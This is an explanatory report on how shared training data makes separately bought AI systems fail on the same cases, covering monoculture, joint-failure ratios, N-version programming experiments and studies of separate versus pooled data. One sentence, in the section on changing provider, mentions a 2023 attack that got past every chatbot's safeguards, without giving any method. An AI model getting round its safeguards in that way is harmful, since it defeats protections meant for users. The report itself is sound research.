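# Diversifying training data as a defence against correlated AI failures

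## What diversifying training data is meant to prevent

Diversifying training data means training AI systems on examples from more than one source, so that a flaw in one source does not reach every system. It is meant to prevent organisations that chose their AI products separately, often from competing vendors, from all making the same mistake about the same case.

Suppose three hospitals buy software to classify photographs of skin lesions, each from a different vendor, partly in the hope that a weakness in one product will affect only one hospital. But all three vendors trained their products on the same public archive, which has no example of a certain rare tumour. A patient with that tumour gets a reassuring result at one hospital, seeks a second opinion at another, and gets the same result. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes the same problem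 for people who apply for loans or jobs. Applying to several firms seems to give an applicant several chances, but if the firms' models share their mistakes, the applicant has something closer to one.

Parts of this invented case have real counterparts. *Deep learning performance on MRI prostate gland segmentation* compared two commercial programs that outline the prostate on scans. One program's developers had used well-known public datasets in its early training, and the makers of several rival products probably had too. The other program's developer said it had used none. This shows that companies reuse public datasets, but not whether products trained on the same dataset make the same mistakes. On missing diagnoses, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 contest had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each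 diagnosis) of 82.0% on familiar kinds of images but 58.8% on a set closer to clinical practice. Diagnoses absent from the training data were especially hard.

A random sample can easily miss a small group. If the group makes up a fraction p of the population, a sample of n records contains none of its members with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group of one in every thousand people and a sample of 1,000 records, that is about 37%. Cohen and colleagues use this case to show how every model trained on the sample can reject the same qualified person while each stays highly accurate overall, because the group is too small to lower average accuracy much.

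### How one dataset reaches many products

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines training data as data "used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". These parameters are numbers inside the model, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the examples.

Few organisations now do all of this themselves. A developer with a great deal of computing power trains a foundation model, a large model that learns from broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Another company then fine-tunes it by continuing the training on a smaller, specialised dataset, and sells the result. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation supplies the language model, the app's developer fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals provide the data for the fine-tuning.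 *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data and now sell separate assistants for attorneys. The assistants and their legal data differ, but both products also depend on the data OpenAI used to train the base models.

The multiplication can be very large. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports 24 million downloads of a single language model, BERT, in one month of 2022.

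A buyer at the end of such a chain can rarely trace it back to the beginning. Hopkins and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, whose ingredients are hard to separate again. A developer usually knows its direct suppliers but little about theirs, so it may fine-tune on a dataset it believes is new when the dataset actually derives from material already in the base model. An organisation trying to diversify what it buys may therefore be unable to tell whether it has succeeded.

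### Monoculture, correlated failure and systemic risk

Kleinberg and Raghavan defined algorithmic monoculture in 2021 as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues widened the term to cover systems that share components such as training data. The three hospitals run three different products, so the wider sense is the relevant one for them. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, uses the narrower sense but identifies the same danger, a greater susceptibility to correlated failures. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop of a single strain. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reasonably warn against treating that analogy as an argument, since a crop failure leaves less food for everyone, whereas a rejected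 applicant may only have changed places with an accepted one.

Correlated failure means that several systems fail on the same inputs more often than their separate error rates would predict. If three models each err on 10% of cases, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on one case in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Bommasani and colleagues measure correlation by dividing the observed rate of joint failure, in which every system gets the same input wrong, by this expected rate. A ratio of 1 is consistent with independent errors, while a ratio of 20 means joint failures are twenty times as common as they would be with independent errors. When every decision-maker turns the same person down, this is called systemic exclusion.

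Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any finding of "too much" agreement depends on what the researcher assumes independence would look like, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Differences in difficulty between cases can by themselves produce a high ratio of observed to expected joint failures. For example, if nine cases in ten are easy, and three models each have a 5% error rate on easy cases and 50% on hard ones, each model's average error rate is 9.5%. Even if the models err independently within the easy cases and within the hard ones, all three fail together about fifteen times as often as they would if each erred independently at 9.5% on every case. A high ratio is a reason to look for shared data, but it does not prove that shared data is the cause.

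Systemic risk is the risk that failures in many places at once damage a whole sector. The idea comes from finance, where the term refers to the breakdown of a system rather than of its parts, according to Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025). Their paper, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, treats the synchronised failure of several AI models as a separate level of systemic risk from the failure of one widely used model. The EU AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so its definition would probably exclude a dozen modest credit-scoring models that failed together.

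A correlated failure is not always systemic. If three hospitals miss the same rare tumour, they have failed the patient terribly, but the health system keeps working. Correlated failures are more worrying when the shared mistake affects many people or a lot of money at once. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the case of traders who use a small group of AI models with overlapping training data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market* (2026).

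### Changing provider without changing the data

Separate AI products can share more than training data. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure (mostly cloud services), training data, pre-trained foundation models, and the applications that people use. One company may operate in several layers, so a product can depend on the same provider for more than one of them.

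Shared faults look different depending on where they start. When a cloud service goes down, every product that runs on it stops, whatever the input, and users notice within minutes. When a provider updates a base model, products built on it may start to behave in unexpected ways, and Hopkins and colleagues point out that the companies downstream may be unable to reverse the change. A gap in the training data is harder to notice because the products keep running and answer most questions well. The shared error may stay hidden until somebody compares the products' results on cases the gap affects.

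A bank that switches AI providers, and perhaps base models, may still depend on the same training data. Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues argue in *Generative AI Governance* that because the training sets of the leading foundation models overlap, the risk of correlated failure could be far larger than market shares suggest. A market split evenly among five providers would still depend on a single web archive if all five had trained on it. As evidence of common weaknesses, they cite a 2023 attack that got past the safeguards of all the chatbots of the day. The attack does show a common weakness, but it cannot show that shared data caused it, because those models also had similar designs and training methods.

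Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) summarises research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, which found that a company with several AI suppliers may still face simultaneous failures because systems that look independent often share infrastructure and data. The European Central Bank found that one technology can expose financial firms to common risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Diversifying training data does not remove the risk from shared infrastructure, so two models with no training data in common will still go down together if they run in the same data centre and it fails.

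### Diversity within a model's data and between models' data

"More diverse training data" can mean more diversity within one model's data, so that the model learns from many different sources, or more diversity between models' data, so that different models learn from different sources. Increasing one kind can reduce the other. For example, a hospital that adds photographs from ten countries to its archive makes its own model's data more diverse. But if every other hospital then adopts the same archive, all their models learn from the same data.

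In a hypothetical example, three banks assess the same 10,000 creditworthy applicants, and each bank's model wrongly rejects some of them.

| Training data | Wrongly rejected by each bank | Wrongly rejected by all three | Expected if errors were independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three narrow datasets with unrelated gaps | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three narrow datasets with similar gaps | 1,000 | 600 | 10 | 60 |
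| One broad dataset for all three banks | 400 | 300 | 0.64 | about 470 |

If the narrow datasets had unrelated gaps, switching to one broad dataset makes each bank much more accurate but raises the number of people no bank will lend to from 10 to 300. If the narrow datasets had similar gaps, the same switch halves that number, from 600 to 300, even though the models become more alike and the ratio rises from 60 to about 470. To tell whether a broader shared dataset did good or harm, one therefore has to count the people whom every model fails as well as measure how similar the models are.

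Ideally each bank would have a dataset that is both broad and its own, but limited data forces a choice between pooling it and dividing it up. Dividing it does not reduce the chance that every model misses a group entirely. For the one-in-a-thousand group, the chance that three separate samples of 1,000 records all miss it is about 5%. The chance that one pooled sample of 3,000 misses it is the same, and whenever the pooled sample includes the group, all three models can learn from it.

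Dividing the training data can help with other errors. Cohen and colleagues draw on earlier work to compare one model trained on n records, and then copied, with two models trained on half the records each. Let d be the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the available rules are. The average joint error of the two separate models shrinks in proportion to d/n. In the worst case, the copied model's error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to (d/n) × log(n/d). Two different models can therefore fail together less often than two copies of one model, using the same total number of records. The theorem assumes that one of the available rules is perfectly correct, which nobody can promise for medical or credit records. It also concerns the average over all cases, so it guarantees nothing for any particular person.

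### The component-sharing hypothesis

The defence rests on what Bommasani and colleagues call the component-sharing hypothesis: if deployed systems share components, "outcome homogenization will increase", meaning that more people will get a bad outcome from every system they deal with. They meant both shared training data and shared foundation models, and their experiments supported the hypothesis more clearly for data than for models.

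The case for diversifying training data depends on three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: different data leads to different errors, different errors lead to fewer joint failures, and fewer joint failures lead to less harm.

Datasets from different sources may lack the same kinds of data. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a test in which AI tools for dermatology did worse on darker skin tones and uncommon diseases. If most archives are short of such images, vendors that train on different archives will still fail the same patients. In that test, fine-tuning aimed at the performance gap reduced it, which suggests that the content of a new source matters more than the number of sources.

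Different errors reduce joint failures only if the separate models do not become much worse. Suppose the three banks replace their broad common dataset with small private ones, and each now wrongly rejects 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants instead of 400. If the errors are independent, all three banks wrongly reject only 80 people, down from 300. That may be a fair trade for someone who can apply to all three, but a similar trade is bad for a patient who will visit only one hospital and gains nothing if another hospital would have made a different mistake.

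Hedden and Raghavan dispute the step from joint failures to harm, although Raghavan, with Kleinberg, also modelled the harms of monoculture among competing employers. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without whether the employers use one ranking or ninety, though using different rankings changes who those ten are. That could still matter a lot. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each available algorithm ranked all the members of one group or another last, a single shared algorithm would be sure to shut a group out, while a mixture might not. But they see no general reason to expect more exclusion under monoculture.

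Their argument depends on the number of places being fixed. It is much weaker for the three hospitals, because a correct diagnosis for one patient does not prevent another patient from getting one.

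## How shared data makes separate systems fail together

Suppose three AI systems each err on 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three fail on the same case 0.0125% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), or once in 8,000 cases. If the systems are identical, all three fail on the same 5% of cases, or once in 20. Each system is 95% accurate either way, so a buyer who knows only the accuracy figures cannot tell how often the systems will fail together.

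Real systems fall somewhere in between. Shared training data pushes them towards the identical end, but so do other factors, and diversifying the data can only undo the data's share of the effect. Software engineers studied a similar problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make aircraft and nuclear reactors safer by running several separately written programs side by side. Their results help show how much independence to expect from separately trained AI models.

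### The effective number of models

The effective number of models in a correlated group is the number of independent models the group is equivalent to. For N equally accurate models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). The correlation is 0 if an error by one model is no guide to errors by another, and 1 if the models always err together. *The Universe of Universes* (Franklin and Jain, 2026) applies this formula to groups of language models. Five models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Adding more models would hardly help, because at that correlation the effective number can never exceed 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

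The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the errors of N estimates have the same variance and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times that of a single estimate. The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance.

It does not measure how often all the models fail at once. For example, three systems with 5% error rates could be uncorrelated in every pair, and so count as three full models, yet all fail together on 0.25% of cases, twenty times the rate expected if their failures were independent. This would happen if, whenever any two of the systems failed, the third did too.

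Correlated errors also limit what an ensemble can achieve by voting. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) calculated this limit for yes-or-no questions, using a model in which errors depend partly on a difficulty shared by all the systems and partly on each system's own noise. If each system errs on 5% of questions and the shared difficulty accounts for half the variation, even the best combination of infinitely many systems gets 1% of the questions wrong. With independent errors, that figure would fall towards zero.

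### Some inputs are harder than others

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why systems can fail together even if their builders never communicate. They studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a computer runs them all and uses the majority output.

Imagine all the programs that such teams might write. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them that would fail on x, so that θ measures how difficult the input is. Two programs picked at random fail independently on any particular x, and both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will come up. Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the average of θ², which equals

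(mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The squared mean is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. If some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, and separately built programs will on average fail together more often than independent ones. Seeing one program fail is evidence that the input is hard, which makes it more likely that the next program will fail too.

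The effect can be large. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and each system errs on 1% of the easy inputs and 41% of the hard ones. Each system's average error rate is then 5%. But three separately built systems will all fail on about 0.69% of inputs (0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.41³), some 55 times the rate expected if their errors were independent, and almost all of these joint failures will be on hard inputs. The correlation between any two of the systems is only about 0.3, which gives an effective number of 1.9 models. Two independent models would fail together on just 0.25% of inputs, so the effective number makes the three systems look safer than they are.

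Eckhardt and Lee calculated how much this could weaken a majority vote. In one of their hypothetical examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the differences in difficulty they assumed between inputs, it takes seventeen. On inputs that more than half of all possible programs would get wrong, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong result more likely.

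The same reasoning applies to trained models, but an input can be hard for them for different reasons. A blurred photograph of a skin lesion may be hard for any model, whatever its training data. A sharp photograph of a rare tumour may be hard only because the training data has no examples of that tumour, which a different dataset could fix.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers relied on separately written programs before researchers had properly tested whether such programs fail independently. Airbus, for instance, used two in the system that controls the slats and flaps of its A310. The classic test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

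Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

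Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, one would expect more than one program to fail on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults involved students from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. At least two students missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. One explanation Knight and Leveson suggested was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get them wrong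 in the same way. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had tested.

These programs shared no code, but they failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. We should therefore not expect AI models to fail independently just because vendors stop sharing training data. However, the experiment covered only one task, and the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines).

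Extra versions can still help. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority votes among three of the students' programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared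 in programs written by agents from different vendors and in different programming languages.

The agents' models probably learned from much of the same text, and Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible cause. But the students also shared mistakes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of shared data from the effect of difficult geometry.

Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That drop overstates the benefit of voting, because a single bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times. Voting was effective at overruling one unusually bad program, but much less effective at correcting a mistake that many programs shared.

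### Making the hard cases different

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams have to use different methods. An input that is hard for a program built by method A may be easy for one built by method B, so each method has its own difficulty function. The probability that both programs fail is then

(mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

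The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

The table shows the effect for two systems. For each system, a tenth of all inputs are hard. Each errs on 41% of its hard inputs and 1% of the others, which gives an average error rate of 5%. Only the overlap between the two systems' hard inputs changes.

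| Inputs that are hard for both systems | Inputs on which both fail |
|---|---|
| 10% (the same inputs are hard for both) | 1.69% |
| 1% (the overlap expected by chance) | 0.25% |
| None | 0.09% |

A second training dataset is therefore most useful if it is strong where the first is weak. For example, a small archive that specialises in rare tumours may fill gaps in a large general one.

Using different AI models seems to help, though far less than the best case in the table. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems, then took majority votes among three programs at a time. Voting achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have given when one model wrote all three programs, and 44% when the programs came from at least two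 models. Changing only the wording of the instructions made little difference, and no combination of models did better than the best model alone. The programs also failed together more on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values, than on ordinary ones, as one would expect if shared failures are concentrated on hard cases.

### Bad samples and bad luck in training

None of this yet shows what sharing a dataset adds. Cohen and colleagues study this by separating two kinds of chance in training. The first is which records end up in the dataset. The second is randomness in the training process, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of the records. A number called the random seed fixes this second kind, so training on the same data with a new seed can produce a different model.

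For a particular case, such as one loan applicant, let q be the probability that a newly trained model gets it wrong, counting both kinds of chance. If k banks each train a model on a separate sample, the models' errors on this applicant are independent, and the probability that all of them get it wrong is qᵏ. With three banks and q at 10%, that is 0.1%.

If the banks share one sample, how often they all fail the applicant depends on whether errors come from the sample or the seed. At one extreme, a tenth of all possible samples are bad for this applicant, and every model trained on a bad sample errs, whatever its seed. All three banks then fail the applicant together 10% of the time, and training more models on the same sample does not help. At the other extreme, every sample is equally good, but a tenth of the seeds produce a model that errs. If each bank uses its own seed, all three fail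 together only 0.1% of the time, as they would with separate samples.

A rare tumour missing from an archive causes the first kind of failure. A lesion close to the boundary between two diagnoses might cause the second, if small chance differences in training decide which diagnosis it gets.

Separate samples make errors independent on any given case, but not across all cases, because q is higher for some cases than for others. It therefore plays the same role as θ in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. In the example with easy and hard inputs, three systems failed together on 0.69% of inputs even though only the difficulty of the inputs linked them. Replacing three identical models with three trained on separate samples could reduce joint failure from 5% to 0.69%, but no further unless the hard cases became easier or were no longer hard for all three models.

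### When a group is missing from the data

If three banks share a single sample of 1,000 records, there is a 37% chance that it includes nobody from the group in the earlier example, which makes up one in every thousand people. If each bank has its own separate sample of that size, the chance that all three miss the group is only about 5%. One pooled sample of 3,000 has the same 5% chance of missing it, so the whole benefit comes from having more data, not from keeping the data separate. Pooling is also better for each bank individually, because a bank with only its own 1,000 records still has a 37% chance of having no records from the group.

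Pooling does even better if a model needs more than one example to learn from. If it needs at least two, the chance that all three separate samples contain too few is about 40%, against 20% for the pooled one. Separate samples can still reduce other kinds of error, including some that would remain in one model trained on the whole pool. But a study that compares one small shared dataset with several separate ones will exaggerate the benefit of separation unless it keeps the total number of records the same.

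Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can make up for the missing records. To keep the chance that all the models fail on a case to at most γ, the amount of data has to grow in proportion to log(1/γ). For the one-in-a-thousand group, cutting the chance of missing it to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and cutting it to 0.1% takes about 6,900.

The proof rests on a simple kind of problem. In one example, there are 1,000 equally common types of case, and the right answer is "yes" for one type and "no" for the rest. If the sample does not include the "yes" type, the models are trained only on examples of "no". They could still guess, but a model with an error rate of at most 1% can answer "yes" for no more than 11 types, so three such models can cover at most 33. A sample of 1,000 records leaves about 370 types unseen. When the "yes" type is among them, it is equally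 likely to be any of them, so all three models will miss it at least nine times in ten.

Real groups are rarely so isolated. A model may correctly judge an applicant from a group missing from its training data because the applicant resembles people in that data. The proof shows only that nobody can guarantee this in general.

### When training again on the same data is enough

If errors come mainly from randomness in training, institutions can share a dataset and still fail separately. The condition Cohen and colleagues give for this is that retraining a model on a fresh sample with the same seed is unlikely to change its answer on any particular case. The data then has little influence on which models fail, so most of the influence must come from the seed, which each institution can choose for itself. A method that gives very stable results from one sample to the next can therefore produce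 useful variety between seeds.

More precisely, if q is below one half, for at least a proportion 1 − √s of samples, the probability that k models trained on the same sample all fail is at most (2q + √s)ᵏ. With q at 5%, s at 0.0001 and three models, this limit is about 0.13%, and it holds for at least 99% of samples. But the amount of data required grows roughly with 1/s², which is 100 million in this example. Cohen and colleagues conclude that separate samples are more practical unless an institution needs such stable results for some other reason.

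A related idea is to choose different models that fit the same data about equally well. Many such models often exist, and they can make different predictions about the same person, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose three banks assess the same 10,000 applicants, and each bank's model is wrong about 500 of them. The number of applicants whom all three models get wrong could be anything from 0 to 500. In principle, the banks could choose models whose mistakes overlap as little as possible without giving up accuracy.

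Cohen and colleagues point out that multiplicity only makes it possible to have a set of models whose errors do not overlap. Many models that look quite different may still fail the same person, and knowing that alternatives exist is not enough to find such a set. Disagreement between models is not valuable in itself, since it can simply mean that one model has made an extra mistake.

There are practical obstacles too. Competing banks would have to coordinate, or at least know which mistakes each other's models make. They would also need test cases to measure how much those mistakes overlap, and a group missing from their only dataset will also be missing from the tests.

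Retraining also does little about a fault in a shared foundation model. Suppose that on a certain case, a quarter of the models fine-tuned from one faulty foundation model give the wrong answer, while four other foundation models cause no errors. A vendor that picks one of the five at random has a 5% chance of failing on the case. If three vendors each pick separately, they all fail 0.0125% of the time. If all three use the same randomly chosen foundation model, they all fail about 0.31% of the time, 25 times as often, even if each fine-tunes it on separate data. Sharing may do no harm if every available foundation model is equally likely to cause the error, but on average it can never reduce joint failure on a given case.

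### Separate samples from one biased population

Separate samples protect against bad luck in which records each institution drew, but not against a bias in the population they all draw from.

If lenders have always refused loans to seasonal workers, three lenders could build separate datasets from their own customers' histories, and none would contain a seasonal worker who had repaid a loan. If a model trained on such data wrongly rejects a reliable seasonal worker 98% of the time, three separately trained models will all do so 94% of the time (0.98³). The formula qᵏ still holds, but joint failure remains likely when q is close to 1. Collecting more records of the same kind could make it more likely, because every model would be more certain to learn the same wrong rule.

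The guarantees that Cohen and colleagues prove do not cover this situation, because they assume that the training records are correctly labelled and come from the same population as the people the models will judge. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that errors in shared labels can themselves cause correlated failures.

Data gathered in a different way would help these lenders. A lender that trained its model on rent payments, for instance, might see that many seasonal workers pay reliably, even if its model was worse at judging homeowners. Its hard cases would then differ from the other lenders', and Littlewood and Miller found that diversity reduces joint failure most under that condition.

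## Experiments that give models separate or different data

In theory, training models on separate samples from one source should reduce joint failure somewhat, and training them on different kinds of data can reduce it further. The obvious test is to train models in the same way on either shared or different data, then count how often they all fail on the same case. Very few experiments do exactly this. Some experiments changed the training method along with the data, and many report only each model's accuracy, which doesn't show whether the models made the same mistakes.

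### The homogenization ratio

Bommasani and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used the ratio of observed to expected joint failures, which they call the homogenization ratio.

Suppose two models judge the same four people, and each gets two of them wrong. Both have an error rate of 50%, so if their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong about 25% of people. If they are wrong about the same two people, the observed rate is 50% and the ratio of observed to expected is 2 (0.5/0.25). If they are wrong about different people, the models never misjudge the same person and the ratio is 0.

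The highest possible ratio depends on the error rates. Two models that are each wrong half the time cannot score above 2, even if they are identical. Two identical models with 10% error rates score 10, and three score 100. A ratio of 2 can therefore mean that the models' errors overlap completely or only a little, so comparisons are safest between groups of models that are about equally accurate. Bommasani and colleagues also describe an alternative measure, the rate of joint failure divided by the error rate of the most accurate model. It gives the share, from 0 to 1, of the most accurate model's mistakes that all the others repeat.

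### The same records or separate records

Bommasani and colleagues compared two ways of assigning training data to models. In the "fixed" setting, every model trained on the same n records, while in the "disjoint" setting, each model trained on its own n records. For example, two models might train on the same 100 credit contracts or on two separate sets of 100.

One dataset, German Credit, describes 1,000 credit contracts. One model predicted whether a loan was good or bad, and another predicted whether the customer had borrowed more than 2,000 marks. A second dataset came from a US census survey of 3.6 million people. Three models predicted whether a person had a job, how the person's income compared with the poverty line, and whether the person had health insurance. A third dataset covered about 22,000 law students.

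They repeated the comparison with four kinds of model: logistic regression, support vector machines, gradient-boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They drew five samples for each amount of training data and trained on each sample five times, which makes 25 trials per amount.

Models trained on the same records generally had a higher homogenization ratio than models trained on separate records, although their error rates were almost the same. A likely reason is that when a sample has too few people of a certain kind, every model trained on it is bad at judging such people, whatever it is predicting about them.

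With logistic regression on the census data, however, the two settings sometimes gave similar ratios, and at some sizes the models with separate records failed together more. All the models fail together on only a few people, so a handful of cases can change the ratio a lot. The 25 trials also include only five different samples of data, and training logistic regression again on the same sample changes almost nothing, so they provide less evidence than 25 independent trials would.

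The gap between the two settings shrank as the datasets grew. This makes sense if the harm came from chance in sampling, since two random samples of 100 people can differ a lot, while two samples of 100,000 contain nearly the same mix. But on the law student and German credit data, models that shared records still failed together more often, even at dataset sizes where the error rates in the two settings had become identical.

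The shared mistakes were concentrated on particular individuals more than on particular racial groups. In the example with four people, suppose that both models fail one Black person and one white person, and get the other Black person and the other white person right. Each model then errs on half of each group, so a ratio calculated from the groups' error rates is 1, which would indicate no problem, while the ratio for individuals is 2. Similarly, in the census data, the ratios for racial groups were close to 1 and those for individuals were consistently higher. An audit that only compares average outcomes between groups could therefore miss people whom every model fails.

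Jo's warning about the choice of baseline matters less here. Some people are harder to classify than others, which raises the ratio in both settings, but both settings used the same people, tasks and kinds of model. A consistent difference between the ratios is therefore good evidence that sharing records had an effect.

The experiment differs from a case in which three banks judge the same loan application, because its models predicted different things about each person, whereas the banks' models would all predict whether the applicant will repay. Sharing data might do more harm in the banks' case, because the models would share labels, including any wrong ones, as well as people.

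The disjoint setting also used more records in total than the fixed one, three times as many with three models. Bommasani and colleagues therefore showed that sharing a small dataset can be harmful, but they did not show that keeping data separate is better than pooling it.

### When sharing a foundation model made failures less alike

Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether models fail together more often if they share a foundation model. They used photographs of celebrities and trained one model to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. They did this in three ways:

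- They trained both models from scratch on the celebrity photographs.
- They fine-tuned CLIP, a foundation model that had learned from images and text on the web.
- They left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, a method called probing.

The models trained from scratch had the highest homogenization ratio, followed by the probed models and then the fine-tuned ones. The researchers had expected the models trained from scratch to have the lowest ratio, because those models had no foundation model in common.

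They attribute this to the training data. The models trained from scratch had seen only the celebrity photographs, so they could easily pick up the quirks of that collection. The other models had also benefited from CLIP's much larger set of web images, which may have kept them from relying on those quirks.

If this is right, sharing a broad dataset can be safer than sharing a narrow one. But this is a conjecture that Bommasani and colleagues did not test separately. They could have done so by training the from-scratch models on different photographs, or on many more of them. The result also comes from only two tasks, each with five training runs per method. They had planned to include eyeglasses and neckties, but these were so easy for the models that nobody was misclassified on all four tasks.

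The experiment with text fitted the original expectation better. The researchers adapted one language model, RoBERTa, to four tasks, such as classifying film reviews and detecting hate speech. Probing, which leaves the whole foundation model unchanged, gave the highest ratio. Ordinary fine-tuning gave about the same ratio as a lighter method that left 99.92% of the parameters unchanged, so the number of shared parameters is a poor guide to how often models fail together. None of the language models was trained from scratch, so the experiment cannot show whether the surprising result for images also holds for text.

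### From a new random seed to a new dataset

Two random samples of the same census contain much the same kinds of people. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied much larger differences. They gathered 82 models that classify images and compared them with a standard one, a ResNet-50 trained on a well-known collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. They arranged the comparisons as a ladder, from the smallest change in training to the largest:

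1. the same model with a new random seed;
2. different training settings, such as the learning rate (51 models);
3. a different architecture (17 models);
4. a different training objective on the same data (two models);
5. a different, usually much larger, dataset (12 models).

Most of the analysis used only models with an accuracy of between 74% and 78%, so that a pair could not look good merely because one model was much better. The measure was the number of test images that one model in a pair got right and the other got wrong. This number rose with each increase in how differently the two models were trained, and was highest when they had trained on different datasets.

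These differences made the models more accurate in combination. ResNet-50 alone classified 76.5% of the images correctly, and ALIGN, which had learned by matching web images to their accompanying text, classified 75.5% correctly. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined the two, usually using the more confident model's prediction, accuracy rose to 83.4%.

An ensemble's accuracy can only put an upper limit on how often both models are wrong. Here the limit is 16.6% of the images, assuming that combining the two models never turned two wrong answers into a right one. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 5.8%. The true figure could be anywhere up to the limit, so the models may still have failed together much more often than independent ones would.

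CLIP also did better on pictures of human-made things, while ResNet-50 did better on pictures of nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that this is because the two models learned from datasets collected separately and in very different ways. Models that differed only in architecture also had different strengths, but these were not related to the subject of the picture. This is some of the best evidence that a new dataset can change which cases are hard, instead of just adding random variation.

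However, the rise to 83.4% was not due to data alone, since ALIGN also had a different training objective from ResNet-50. The pairs of models whose errors overlapped least tended to differ in both data and objective. Only two models were included at the step for training objectives, so it is hard to estimate how much that change contributed by itself. A cleaner experiment would train the same architecture with the same objective on two unrelated datasets of equal size.

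A less accurate model can still improve an ensemble. Adding a version of CLIP with 63.3% accuracy to a ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy raised accuracy to 77.7%. In another test, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a model that was 82.9% accurate and reached 86.7% by adding only models below 77.5%, chosen for how much they improved the ensemble. A weaker model from an unusual source may therefore be worth adding, though the 1.5-point gain from CLIP is much smaller than the gain of nearly seven points from ALIGN.

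### Models that learn from one another's output

Training data can also become less varied over time. As people publish more text written by AI, later models learn from the output of earlier ones. When this happens repeatedly, the quality of the models can decline, which is called model collapse. A model never reproduces its training data perfectly, and rare facts are the easiest to lose. If a fact is missing from a model's training data, neither that model nor any model trained only on its output can recover it. If all developers use the same pool of text, their models may all lose the same facts.

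Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several different models would resist this decline better than one. They randomly divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text, about 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words), among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. With 16 copies, each had about 50,000 tokens.

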